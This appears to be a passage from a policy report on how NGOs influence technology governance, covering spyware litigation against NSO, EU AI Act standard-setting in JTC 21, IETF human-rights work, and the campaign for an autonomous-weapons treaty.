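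WhatsApp returned to court in June 2026 and accused NSO of violating the order with new phishing attempts. An engineer testified that he had found 23 accounts with technical signs of NSO testing, but WhatsApp would not reveal exactly how he had recognised them. On 16 October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) quotes her view that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now replied that forcing companies to expose their detection methods would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Krapiva is right about the danger, but a court cannot easily punish a company that has had no chance to test the evidence. NGOs avoid part of this problem by publishing their methods, although this helps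 NSO evade detection.

NSO has appealed against the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026), and the parties were still exchanging written arguments in August 2026. The brief that the eleven NGOs filed in support of WhatsApp gives more pages to US national security than to journalists and activists, presumably because the judges may find the security argument harder to dismiss.

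Forensic evidence from NGOs should matter more when victims sue on their own, since victims have no server records. Citizen Lab and Access Now found Pegasus on the phones of 35 people in El Salvador, most of them journalists, and some of the journalists sued NSO in the United States. A judge dismissed the case, and the journalists appealed. EPIC's *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses* argues that the WhatsApp trial disproved NSO's claim that an American court was too inconvenient a venue for such cases.

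### Inquiries in Europe

The European Parliament opened an inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware in March 2022, after the Pegasus Project and further findings by Citizen Lab in Poland. NGO evidence was decisive in starting the inquiry, because the governments involved did not want to expose themselves and few victims would otherwise have known about the attacks. The committee finished its report in May 2023 and criticised several member states, but it could not make their intelligence services open their files, and its recommendations were not binding.

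National investigations can go further if the government cooperates. In December 2021 Citizen Lab found Pegasus on the phone of Roman Giertych, a Polish lawyer who represented opposition politicians. The ruling Law and Justice party lost power two years later, and the new government began to examine what its predecessor had done. On 1 December 2026 prosecutors announced charges against nine people in connection with Pegasus (Starks 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). The justice minister alleged that a former national prosecutor had requested the surveillance of Giertych and received weekly reports on his private conversations.

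NGO evidence helped in Poland by showing the new authorities where to look, but the charges also required an election that changed the government and access to official records. Victims in a country where the same party stays in power cannot count on either.

Tusk also claimed that NSO had "full access" to what the Polish services collected. NSO has long denied having such access, and Tusk published no proof. Amnesty told Starks that NSO's internal documents show that the company monitors customers' systems and runs the infrastructure that delivers the spyware. That would make it harder for NSO to claim it did not know about abuse, though it would not prove that its staff read the messages.

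Jurisdiction has limited investigators elsewhere. Access Now's brief cites a January 2026 El País report that Israel had blocked a Spanish judicial investigation into Pegasus. A court in Madrid cannot compel an Israeli company to answer questions without Israel's help.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools. Governments, technology companies, researchers and NGOs take part. The process produced a code of practice for states at a meeting in Paris in April 2025. More than twenty governments endorsed the code, but Israel did not.

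The code is a voluntary commitment. It asks governments to control exports, set legal limits on their own use of spyware, provide independent oversight, avoid irresponsible vendors and support victims. It does not ban spyware. Many of the governments that endorsed it want to keep using spyware against criminals, and France had considered buying Pegasus until the president's office vetoed the deal in late 2020.

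NGO evidence helped here too. Years of documented cases had made it difficult for governments to treat abuse as a few isolated mistakes, and NGOs commented on the code during its drafting. But the sponsors also worried about spyware on their own officials' phones, and would probably have wanted some agreement for that reason alone. The code has no inspectors or penalties, so checking whether signatories comply is again left largely to the people who examine phones.

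### New vendors, new cases and weaker sanctions

Restrictions on one company do little to shrink a market with many sellers. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 connected entities in 42 countries. One newer vendor, Paragon, presented itself as more responsible than NSO. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that they had been targeted with Paragon's spyware, and Citizen Lab later confirmed infections on journalists' phones in Europe.

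The United States has meanwhile relaxed some of its sanctions. In 2024 it imposed financial sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa, the consortium behind the Predator spyware. On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed three of these people, Merom Harpaz, Andrea Gambazzi and Sara Hamou, from the list (The Record, *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*). A U.S. Senate (2026) letter complained that the Treasury had given the responsible committee no justification, and asked for a briefing by the end of February.

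An Amnesty investigation published earlier that month had found evidence that Intellexa could remotely access the systems of customers who used Predator. The removals went ahead anyway, which suggests that forensic evidence has little influence on a government that has changed its priorities.

In Serbia, investigators uncovered new spyware attacks on the student movement that grew out of a deadly station roof collapse in 2024. Starks (2026) reports in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* that the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian NGO, counted 14 targets, including a member of parliament. Citizen Lab found that someone had hacked a student's phone with Pegasus between December 2025 and January 2026. Amnesty found a new version of NoviSpy, a different spyware, on two other devices. In October, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) identified Vladan Đokić,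 the rector of the University of Belgrade, as another confirmed Pegasus victim.

SHARE's work with Citizen Lab and Amnesty follows the boomerang pattern, but the publicity has not stopped the attacks. Investigators had reported both kinds of spyware in Serbia before the latest wave, which SHARE called the largest so far.

### The limits of starting from victims

Investigators can examine only the people who come to them, so they miss anyone who never suspects an attack or who distrusts foreign organisations. Known victims are therefore disproportionately journalists and activists with good contacts, and nobody can use their cases to estimate how often governments use spyware properly. The list leaked in 2021 gave investigators a rare chance to look for victims who had not come forward.

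Server records also give a rough idea of the scale of attacks. Amnesty identified 379 web addresses of the kind used to deliver Pegasus and found 1,748 apparent delivery attempts through 23 of them. It concluded that there might have been thousands of attacks in three years. The data could not show who the targets were or how many attempts succeeded.

Identifying the spyware is also much easier than identifying the government that used it. In one of the Serbian NoviSpy cases, the infection followed a police interrogation during which officers had taken the phone, so SHARE and Amnesty could point to the Serbian authorities. Pegasus, by contrast, arrives over the internet through servers that conceal the customer. Investigators can sometimes infer the customer from the choice of targets, but that inference is seldom enough for a court. This is partly why penalties so far have fallen mostly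 on vendors, with Poland as the main exception.

Finally, the work depends on phone makers. The recent Serbian cases began when Apple sent warnings to the targets, and SHARE might never have found them otherwise. Apple also decides what an iPhone records, which limits what investigators can find. In 2021 Amnesty asked manufacturers to make phones easier to inspect. Google told the *Washington Post* that Android keeps limited logs by design, because fuller ones could also help attackers. Outside checks on AI developers depend even more on the developers' cooperation.

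## Technical standards for the internet and for AI

Most digital products have to work with other companies' products, so engineers meet in committees to agree on technical standards. NGOs can join many of these committees and try to influence a technology while its designers are still working on it.

### How a standard is made

A standard usually starts with a proposal, often from a company that already has its own method. If enough members of the standards body support the idea, a committee hands it to a working group of experts, who write a draft, collect comments and revise it. At CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, the draft then goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national standards body. Finally, the national bodies vote, and larger countries' votes count for more. The process often takes three years or longer.

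An NGO can join its national standards body and sit on the "mirror committee" that decides how the country will vote, but it normally has to pay a membership fee and persuade the companies on the committee. Liaison or partner status lets an organisation send experts to working groups and comment on drafts, but not vote. People can also take part as individual experts. Experts in a working group speak for themselves or their employers rather than their countries, so a well-prepared person from a small NGO can sometimes change the text.

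### Human rights at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols, or rules for exchanging data, on which the internet runs. It has no formal membership or votes. Anyone can submit a draft, join the public mailing lists or attend its three annual meetings. The chairs of a working group judge whether there is "rough consensus", sometimes by asking the people in the room to hum. After a further review, the IETF publishes the text in a series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). Nobody has to follow an RFC, so it has an effect only if the makers of browsers, phones and servers adopt it.

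Article 19, a London-based NGO named after the free-expression article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, began working at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2014. Its representative, Niels ten Oever, helped set up a human rights group in the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's sister body for longer-term research. In October 2017 this group published RFC 8280, which ten Oever wrote with Corinne Cath, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute.

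Ten Oever and Cath linked human rights to the properties of protocols. Freedom of expression, for example, depends partly on whether a network treats all content alike and how easily somebody can block it. They also examined existing protocols. Every packet of data carries the addresses of its sender and recipient, which network operators can read. Networks need these addresses to deliver the packet, but a government can also use them to see who is communicating with whom. Ten Oever and Cath used such cases to draw up questions for designers, including whether a protocol uses an identifier that stays the same over time and whether it could do without one.

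The clearest example of Article 19 contributing to a protocol change predates these guidelines. Web servers answer requests with numbered codes, such as 404 for a page that does not exist. In 2012 the software developer Tim Bray proposed a new code, 451, for pages withheld for legal reasons. Mark Nottingham, who chaired the working group, later wrote that he had resisted the idea at first. He changed his mind partly because Article 19 and Lumen, a database of takedown requests, wanted to catalogue censorship by searching the web for the code. The IETF approved it in December 2015. Some American newspapers later sent the code to European readers they blocked to avoid complying with EU privacy law. But use of the code is voluntary, and governments that censor in secret will not request that servers send it.

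An NGO can also write a standard if it employs someone with the technical expertise. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union (a national NGO), alone wrote a 2016 standard for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Some servers had been using weak numbers to agree on secret keys, and the standard listed strong ones. The next version of TLS included them.

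NGOs had less to do with other improvements in privacy. After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by US and British agencies in 2013, IETF engineers agreed to treat such monitoring as an attack on the network, and browser companies put a lot of work into encryption. In 2016 a group representing American banks asked the TLS working group to keep an older method that let the banks decrypt traffic inside their own data centres. The working group refused, mainly on security grounds. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, then published a variant of TLS that allowed it, which shows that companies can change forums to get a weaker rule, as the landmine campaign had left a consensus forum to get a stronger one.

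RFC 8280 came from a research group, so it is not an IETF standard and does not bind anyone. Every RFC must include a section on security, but none has to include one on human rights. The group updated its guidelines in 2024, but they are still voluntary, and designers can ignore a human rights reviewer's questions.

Milton Mueller and Farzaneh Badiei argued in *Requiem for a Dream* (2019) that people who try to protect rights through protocols expect too much of them, because rights depend far more on how governments and companies use a network. This seems largely right, but design still matters because encryption makes messages harder for a government to read, whatever its laws allow.

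Human rights can also conflict with each other. A 2018 standard encrypts the lookup that turns a website's name into an address. This hides a person's browsing from the local network, but it can concentrate the lookups at a few large companies. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images, objected that the standard would bypass filters that block such images. An engineer could not have followed the advice of every NGO.

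The IETF is open, but that has not made it easy for NGOs to influence. *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (Cath, 2023) describes how the IETF's abrasive culture drives people away. However, the mailing lists are public, so a researcher can find out who proposed a change and who opposed it, which is much harder with the EU's AI standards.

### Why the EU's AI standards matter legally

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The requirements are general. For example, a provider must reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level, but the Act does not define that level.

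Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the law's details. The European Commission requests them, CEN and CENELEC write them, and the Commission decides whether to cite them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must assume that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. A company can use another method, but must then prove that it meets the law's requirements. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance without an outside auditor, so for many of them the standard will be the most detailed rules they check themselves against.

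The EU has used harmonised standards since the 1980s, mainly for the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. Engineers can measure how fast a toy burns, but it is much harder to measure whether an AI system respects fundamental rights. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels NGO that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published an investigation called *Bias baked in*. It cites two French academics who observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to assess respect for fundamental rights.

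CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It has five working groups, and its standards cover areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not write the standards.

EU law gives four organisations the right to take part in setting technical standards without a vote, and the EU helps pay for their work. ANEC represents consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers, ECOS represents environmental groups, and Small Business Standards represents small firms. According to the European Commission, ANEC has experts in all the working groups and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, while ECOS mostly follows the work. Other NGOs, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights, also take part.

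### Counting the participants

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts on JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own, with 143 names. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee on their profiles, added others whom colleagues named in posts, and found a few more through conference biographies and similar pages.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
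| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| All others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the experts counted. The Commission put the full number of experts at more than 200, so the count covers at most about 70% of them. There is probably a bias in which experts list the committee online, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect one. A consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21, while a civil servant has little to gain from it, so the count may overstate the share of business.

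The Commission replied at the time that industry was indeed in the majority. It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said that civil society experts were "clearly more numerous" than for other safety laws. But a year later it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group sent out in March 2025. It did not give the number of replies or a breakdown.

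The two figures may conflict less than they appear to. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 65 people, or 45%, came from outside companies and consultancies. If just seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the non-industry share would have passed half. The disagreement may be mostly about whom consultants work for, and they do not have to disclose who pays them.

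The national committees deserve more attention than either figure because they control the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society made up 4% of the French AI committee and two of the 89 members in Britain, which still belongs to the European bodies. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One expert described people from seven countries making similar points in a meeting, until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation leader has to present the national committee's agreed position but can help shape it beforehand.

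### Cost, time and secrecy

Companies can treat standards work as a business expense. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their standards work, which covers many products besides AI. The Commission says these grants cover most of the costs. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending meetings and consolidating feedback was a full-time job. An official on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text.

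Much of the text also comes from ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards bodies. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO and IEC documents. The four organisations with a guaranteed place in European standard-setting have no automatic right to attend the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and they would need roughly twice the staff to do so. An NGO may therefore first see a draft after companies have agreed on most of it.

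Newcomers also have trouble getting information. One NGO expert needed nine months to access the documents. The rules bar participants from sharing working documents outside the standards bodies. The code of conduct also restricts naming other participants, although less severely than Corporate Europe Observatory suggested when it quoted a commitment to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of participants. In the full wording, which the Commission supplied, this applies when people use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, and they can ask for consent.

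An NGO that loses an argument in the committee cannot publish the draft or say who blocked its proposal. It therefore cannot easily take the dispute to the press, the way the landmine campaigners did with the American proposals in Oslo, and has to rely on persuading the other experts.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

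It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in a case about building materials, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, brought the later case after asking the Commission for four safety standards, mostly on toys, of the kind that standards bodies normally sell. In March 2024 the court ruled that the Commission had to disclose them because the public has an overriding interest in access to the law. This was a bigger victory for openness than any NGO has won inside JTC 21, but it concerned finished standards rather than drafts.

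The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and sent the Commission questions. The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal. It argued that drafts and minutes were therefore not law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also said it had no list of affiliations to publish, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

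The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude AI companies and their expertise. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but not against the requested transparency, since disclosing that an engineer works for Microsoft would not stop the engineer from taking part. On transparency, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

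In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that the court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure might extend to minutes and participant lists. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman asked for talks on what the Commission could legally require of the standards bodies.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision of 25 November. Anjinho found no maladministration, and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly and is working to involve civil society. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. On 27 November her office announced the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards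 for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies. The complaint led the Commission to explain publicly how it reviews drafts and to report that its own check in February 2025 had found a number of problems with them, but the names, clients and minutes were still not disclosed.

### What changed in the drafts

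The best-documented dispute in JTC 21 was over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation. Large American companies wanted Europe to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard, which would have saved work for companies that already followed it.

The main problem was the meaning of "risk". ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally the organisation's own. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For a company that sells CV-screening software, risk in the ISO sense includes losing customers, and the company may weigh a danger against a business opportunity. Under the Act, the relevant risk is harm to people, such as the software rejecting a qualified applicant because of her sex. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let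 companies balance profit against human rights.

The argument delayed the work by more than a year. JTC 21 then decided to write its own standard, going through the international text line by line and keeping what fitted. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act.

This was a real change in the direction consumer groups and unions wanted, but they cannot take sole credit for it. The committee's chair also thought the international standard was a poor fit, and the Commission could have refused to cite it whatever the NGOs did. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC's experts contributed from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements. Outsiders cannot check which wording they won, because JTC 21's working drafts and minutes are confidential. With the landmine treaty, researchers could compare successive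 drafts and see that the word "primarily" had been removed.

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, shows what is still at stake. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) uses an imaginary hiring tool to explain the difficulty. In the example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. A tool that finds 80% of the qualified people in each group will recommend 40 from A and 16 from B. If it also wrongly recommends 10% of the unqualified people in each group, it adds 5 from A and 8 from B.

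The tool now makes errors at the same rate for both groups, which is one reasonable meaning of fairness. But it recommends 45% of group A and only 24% of group B. Its recommendations are also less reliable for group B, where 16 of the 24 recommended people are qualified (67%), compared with 40 of 45 in group A (89%). When the groups differ in this way, no realistic tool can be fair in all these senses at once, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness to use.

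The draft requires the company itself to decide which groups are at risk, choose and justify a measure of fairness, and set the error it will tolerate before it starts testing. Setting the threshold in advance is a useful safeguard because the company cannot then pick one to fit its results. But the company has to test only its data and the system's output. The draft only recommends testing the system's effects on people in the real world. The company records its choices in a "bias profile" that is available to the authorities but not to the public.

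Those gaps are serious for NGOs. Global Witness, an investigative NGO, found that Facebook showed job adverts for preschool teachers in France to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics to women only 6% of the time, although the adverts did not target either sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France then ruled that the system discriminated. Global Witness found the disparity by examining real-world results, a step the draft leaves optional. The draft went out for public comment in October 2026, so consumer groups and unions can still try to change it.

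### The timetable

The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The quality management standard, EN 18286, appeared first, in July 2026, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October. The others are still in development.

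The delay has also changed the law. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed to hold back the rules for high-risk systems until standards and other support were ready. In 2026, EU legislators instead postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. People affected by these systems will wait longer for protection because a private committee was late. Some experts interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large companies of slowing the work on purpose, but they offered no proof, and the committee had many difficult questions to settle.

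Pressure to finish standards quickly also gives NGOs fewer chances to influence them. Prickett reports in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that CEN and CENELEC announced measures in October 2025 to speed up the work. One of these allows a draft that passes the public enquiry to be published without a separate final vote. Companies get their rules sooner, but NGOs lose their last chance to persuade a national body to vote against the text.

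A 2012 regulation on standardisation guarantees the NGOs a place in the process, but this may also change because the Commission has proposed to replace the regulation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Even a stronger guarantee would not help them with the largest general-purpose AI models, because as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards on those. The Commission instead refers the models' developers to a voluntary code of practice.

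## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI that governments use only for military purposes. Limits on AI in weapons have to come from each country's own policy or from a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, has campaigned for a treaty since 2012. Some of its founders had worked on the campaign to ban landmines, and they borrowed many of its methods. Most governments now say they want binding rules, but they have not begun to negotiate them.

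### Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Suppose a soldier launches a drone over a stretch of road and sets it to attack armoured vehicles. The drone's camera scans the ground, software compares the images with stored examples, and the drone dives at a vehicle when the software finds a close enough match. The soldier chose the area and the type of target but doesn't know which vehicle the drone will hit, or when. With a remotely piloted drone, a person watching a screen chooses the vehicle.

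Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, points out that systems that only suggest targets to an officer are different because a person still approves the attack. The distinction is less clear in practice, since an officer with a few seconds for each suggestion may add very little. Some old weapons do meet the definition. Warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980, and hardly anyone objects to them. Campaigners therefore needed a way to separate the weapons they wanted to ban from those they could accept.

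Article 36, a small British NGO, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in a paper on British policy. The word "meaningful" excludes nominal control, such as an operator pressing a button without knowing what the weapon will hit. Stop Killer Robots wants people to have meaningful control over the choice of target and over "each individual attack". A soldier using an autonomous drone over a road, for example, would need to understand how the software behaves, know who uses the road, and limit the flight so that the situation can't change much before the drone strikes. A ten-minute flight over a road without civilian traffic might qualify, but a week-long flight over a city would not.

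Diplomats soon adopted the phrase "meaningful human control." In 2016 two UN human rights experts recommended banning autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control, and in 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to guarantee it, as Human Rights Watch recounts. The NGO Article 36 used the wording before these governments did, which is fairly good evidence of NGO influence, as is the landmine treaty's clause on survivors.

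However, the campaign's influence was on vocabulary. The United States and Russia both reject the term "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare*. Since 2012, American policy has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves more room to argue that a decision made when programming or launching the weapon is enough. "Meaningful human control" is also popular partly because it is vague. Two governments that both support it could easily disagree about whether a particular drone meets the standard.

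### The precedent of blinding lasers

The campaign wanted a ban before armies used autonomous weapons widely. Governments have rarely agreed to ban a weapon that early, but they did in 1995 for lasers designed to blind people.

Several armies had been working on lasers that can burn the retina from a long distance. Sweden raised the idea of a ban in 1986, and the ICRC brought experts together between 1989 and 1991 to study the injuries. In 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes, while a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes two or three kilometres away. The United States had resisted a ban but changed its policy that September. On 13 October the members of the CCW adopted a protocol on blinding lasers by consensus, at the same Vienna conference where their talks on mines failed.

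The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It allows lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. The United States, Russia and China joined, and no army is known to have since made blinding lasers a regular part of its arsenal.

China cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent in 2016, when it first called for new law on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*. The ban shows that governments can act without waiting for thousands of victims, but it is otherwise a weak precedent. A blinding laser does one thing, which armies could give up while keeping all their other lasers, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Every government also had reason to fear for the eyesight of its own soldiers. And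 the major powers agreed to the laser ban in a consensus forum, so it supports staying in the CCW better than it supports leaving.

### From seven NGOs to the General Assembly

Seven NGOs agreed in New York in 2012 to form the campaign and launched it in London the following year. In between, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 49-page report arguing for a ban. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium in 2013. That November, about a year after it formed, the campaign got the CCW's members to agree to discuss autonomous weapons.

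Talks then went slowly. In 2014, delegates from 87 states listened to presentations by 18 experts. The states met informally for three years before creating a formal Group of Governmental Experts, whose first session was cancelled for lack of money. By 2018, 26 states were calling for a ban, but the group's mandate still covered only discussion.

The campaign turned to people who understood the technology, because it had no surgeons who could describe the victims. In 2015 more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. In 2018 more than 200 technology companies and organisations pledged not to help build autonomous weapons. Engineers can say with authority what software gets wrong, but they have less authority on whether an army needs it,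 a question retired generals had answered for the landmine campaign. Company promises also proved easy to withdraw. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, and its parent company dropped the pledge in February 2025.

Some states resisted campaigners' participation in the talks. Britain's objection kept them out of an informal consultation in 2015, which broke a 20-year practice. In July 2022, Russia and India interrupted an NGO while it was commenting on a draft. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* reports that many states, including the United States, defended the NGO, and the chair let it continue. At the CCW's annual meeting that November, Russia got NGOs removed after the discussion moved into informal session.

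Supporters of a treaty also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly votes on a disarmament resolution first in a committee of all members and then in full session. The figures below come from the campaign's timeline, except those for December 2024, which come from Human Rights Watch (2024).

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
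| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

In autumn 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has therefore been high and roughly flat since the first vote.

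None of these resolutions started negotiations. In the 2023 resolution, the General Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General for a report, and the 2024 one led to two days of talks in New York, which 96 states attended. Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that a few states had weakened the 2024 text to keep formal work inside the CCW. A vote in favour commits a government to very little. The United States voted for the first two resolutions while opposing a treaty.

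### How the campaign counts its supporters

The campaign has its own research team, Automated Decision Research, which tracks what governments say about a binding treaty. According to Stop Killer Robots, the team also monitors weapons with autonomous features. The campaign and its members have published several totals in 2026 that measure different things.

| States | Date | What the number covers |
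|---|---|---|
| 163 | Autumn | Votes for a non-binding UN resolution |
| 130 | August | Countries anywhere that have expressed support for a binding treaty |
| 98 | Mid-November | States at the CCW conference that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one |
| 76 | September | States that supported moving to negotiations |

The total of 130 states in Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) is worldwide and has built up over years. Regional declarations probably account for a good part of it. In February 2023, for instance, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states jointly called for urgent negotiations.

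The figure of 98, from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, covers a single conference. The CCW has only 128 parties, so some of the 130 supporters must be outside it. Egypt, for example, has called for a ban but never ratified the CCW. Other supporters may have stayed away or said nothing that week. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that 32 countries changed their minds. The lower figure is also broader in one respect, since Jurist describes it as including states that were merely open to negotiating.

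The most useful count is the 76 states that Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in September, because it refers to a definite next step. Of these states, 70 were CCW parties, more than half of all parties to the convention. A year earlier, only 42 states had said they were ready to move towards negotiations.

All these lists depend on how someone interprets diplomatic statements, and they can group together governments that want different things. Human Rights Watch once counted China among 30 countries calling for a ban, although China wanted to prohibit only the use of these weapons, which would leave it free to develop them. The campaign counts about a dozen opponents. Judging by the November conference, many other governments were not ready to confront them.

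### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its work in the early hours of 5 September with a report meant as the basis for an agreement. The report described what an autonomous weapon is and affirmed that complying with the law requires "human control and judgment", which combines the campaign's preferred word, "control", with the American one, "judgment". Russia, the United States and some others insisted on cuts. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer mentioned ethics, the design and development of weapons, or whether a weapon's behaviour should be predictable and traceable. The organisation still thought the report was good enough to start negotiations.

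The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference, with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presiding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. They wanted to finish the negotiations within a year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and Pope Leo XIV also wanted binding rules within a year.

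The United States had set out its objections in a working paper on 4 November, which Edwards summarises. It proposed five more years of expert talks leading to a non-binding instrument. It argued that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and that governments could adopt voluntary rules sooner than a treaty and update them as technology changes. It also argued that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratify it, that nobody had shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians.

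The last argument is the most serious. Software that distinguishes a tank from a bus more reliably than a frightened soldier could save lives, and a ban on all autonomy would forbid it. But most supporters of a treaty want to ban only some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so they could accept much of this point. The argument about updating works for technical details, which change quickly, but less well for a rule that a person must be responsible for each attack. The complaint about separate rules applies to every arms treaty, including the laser protocol that the United States joined.

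Russia also held that existing law was enough, but it relied mainly on procedural tactics. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that it objected to the agenda on the first day. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Politico's account that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates negotiated informally to get around its veto. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately wasting time, whereas the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept. On the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of countries outside the CCW.

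Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. The Guardian listed both countries among those favouring a non-binding agreement, which seems to oversimplify France's position. In the final hours, some of the strongest supporters of a treaty, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, softened their positions. A Brazilian diplomat explained that they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

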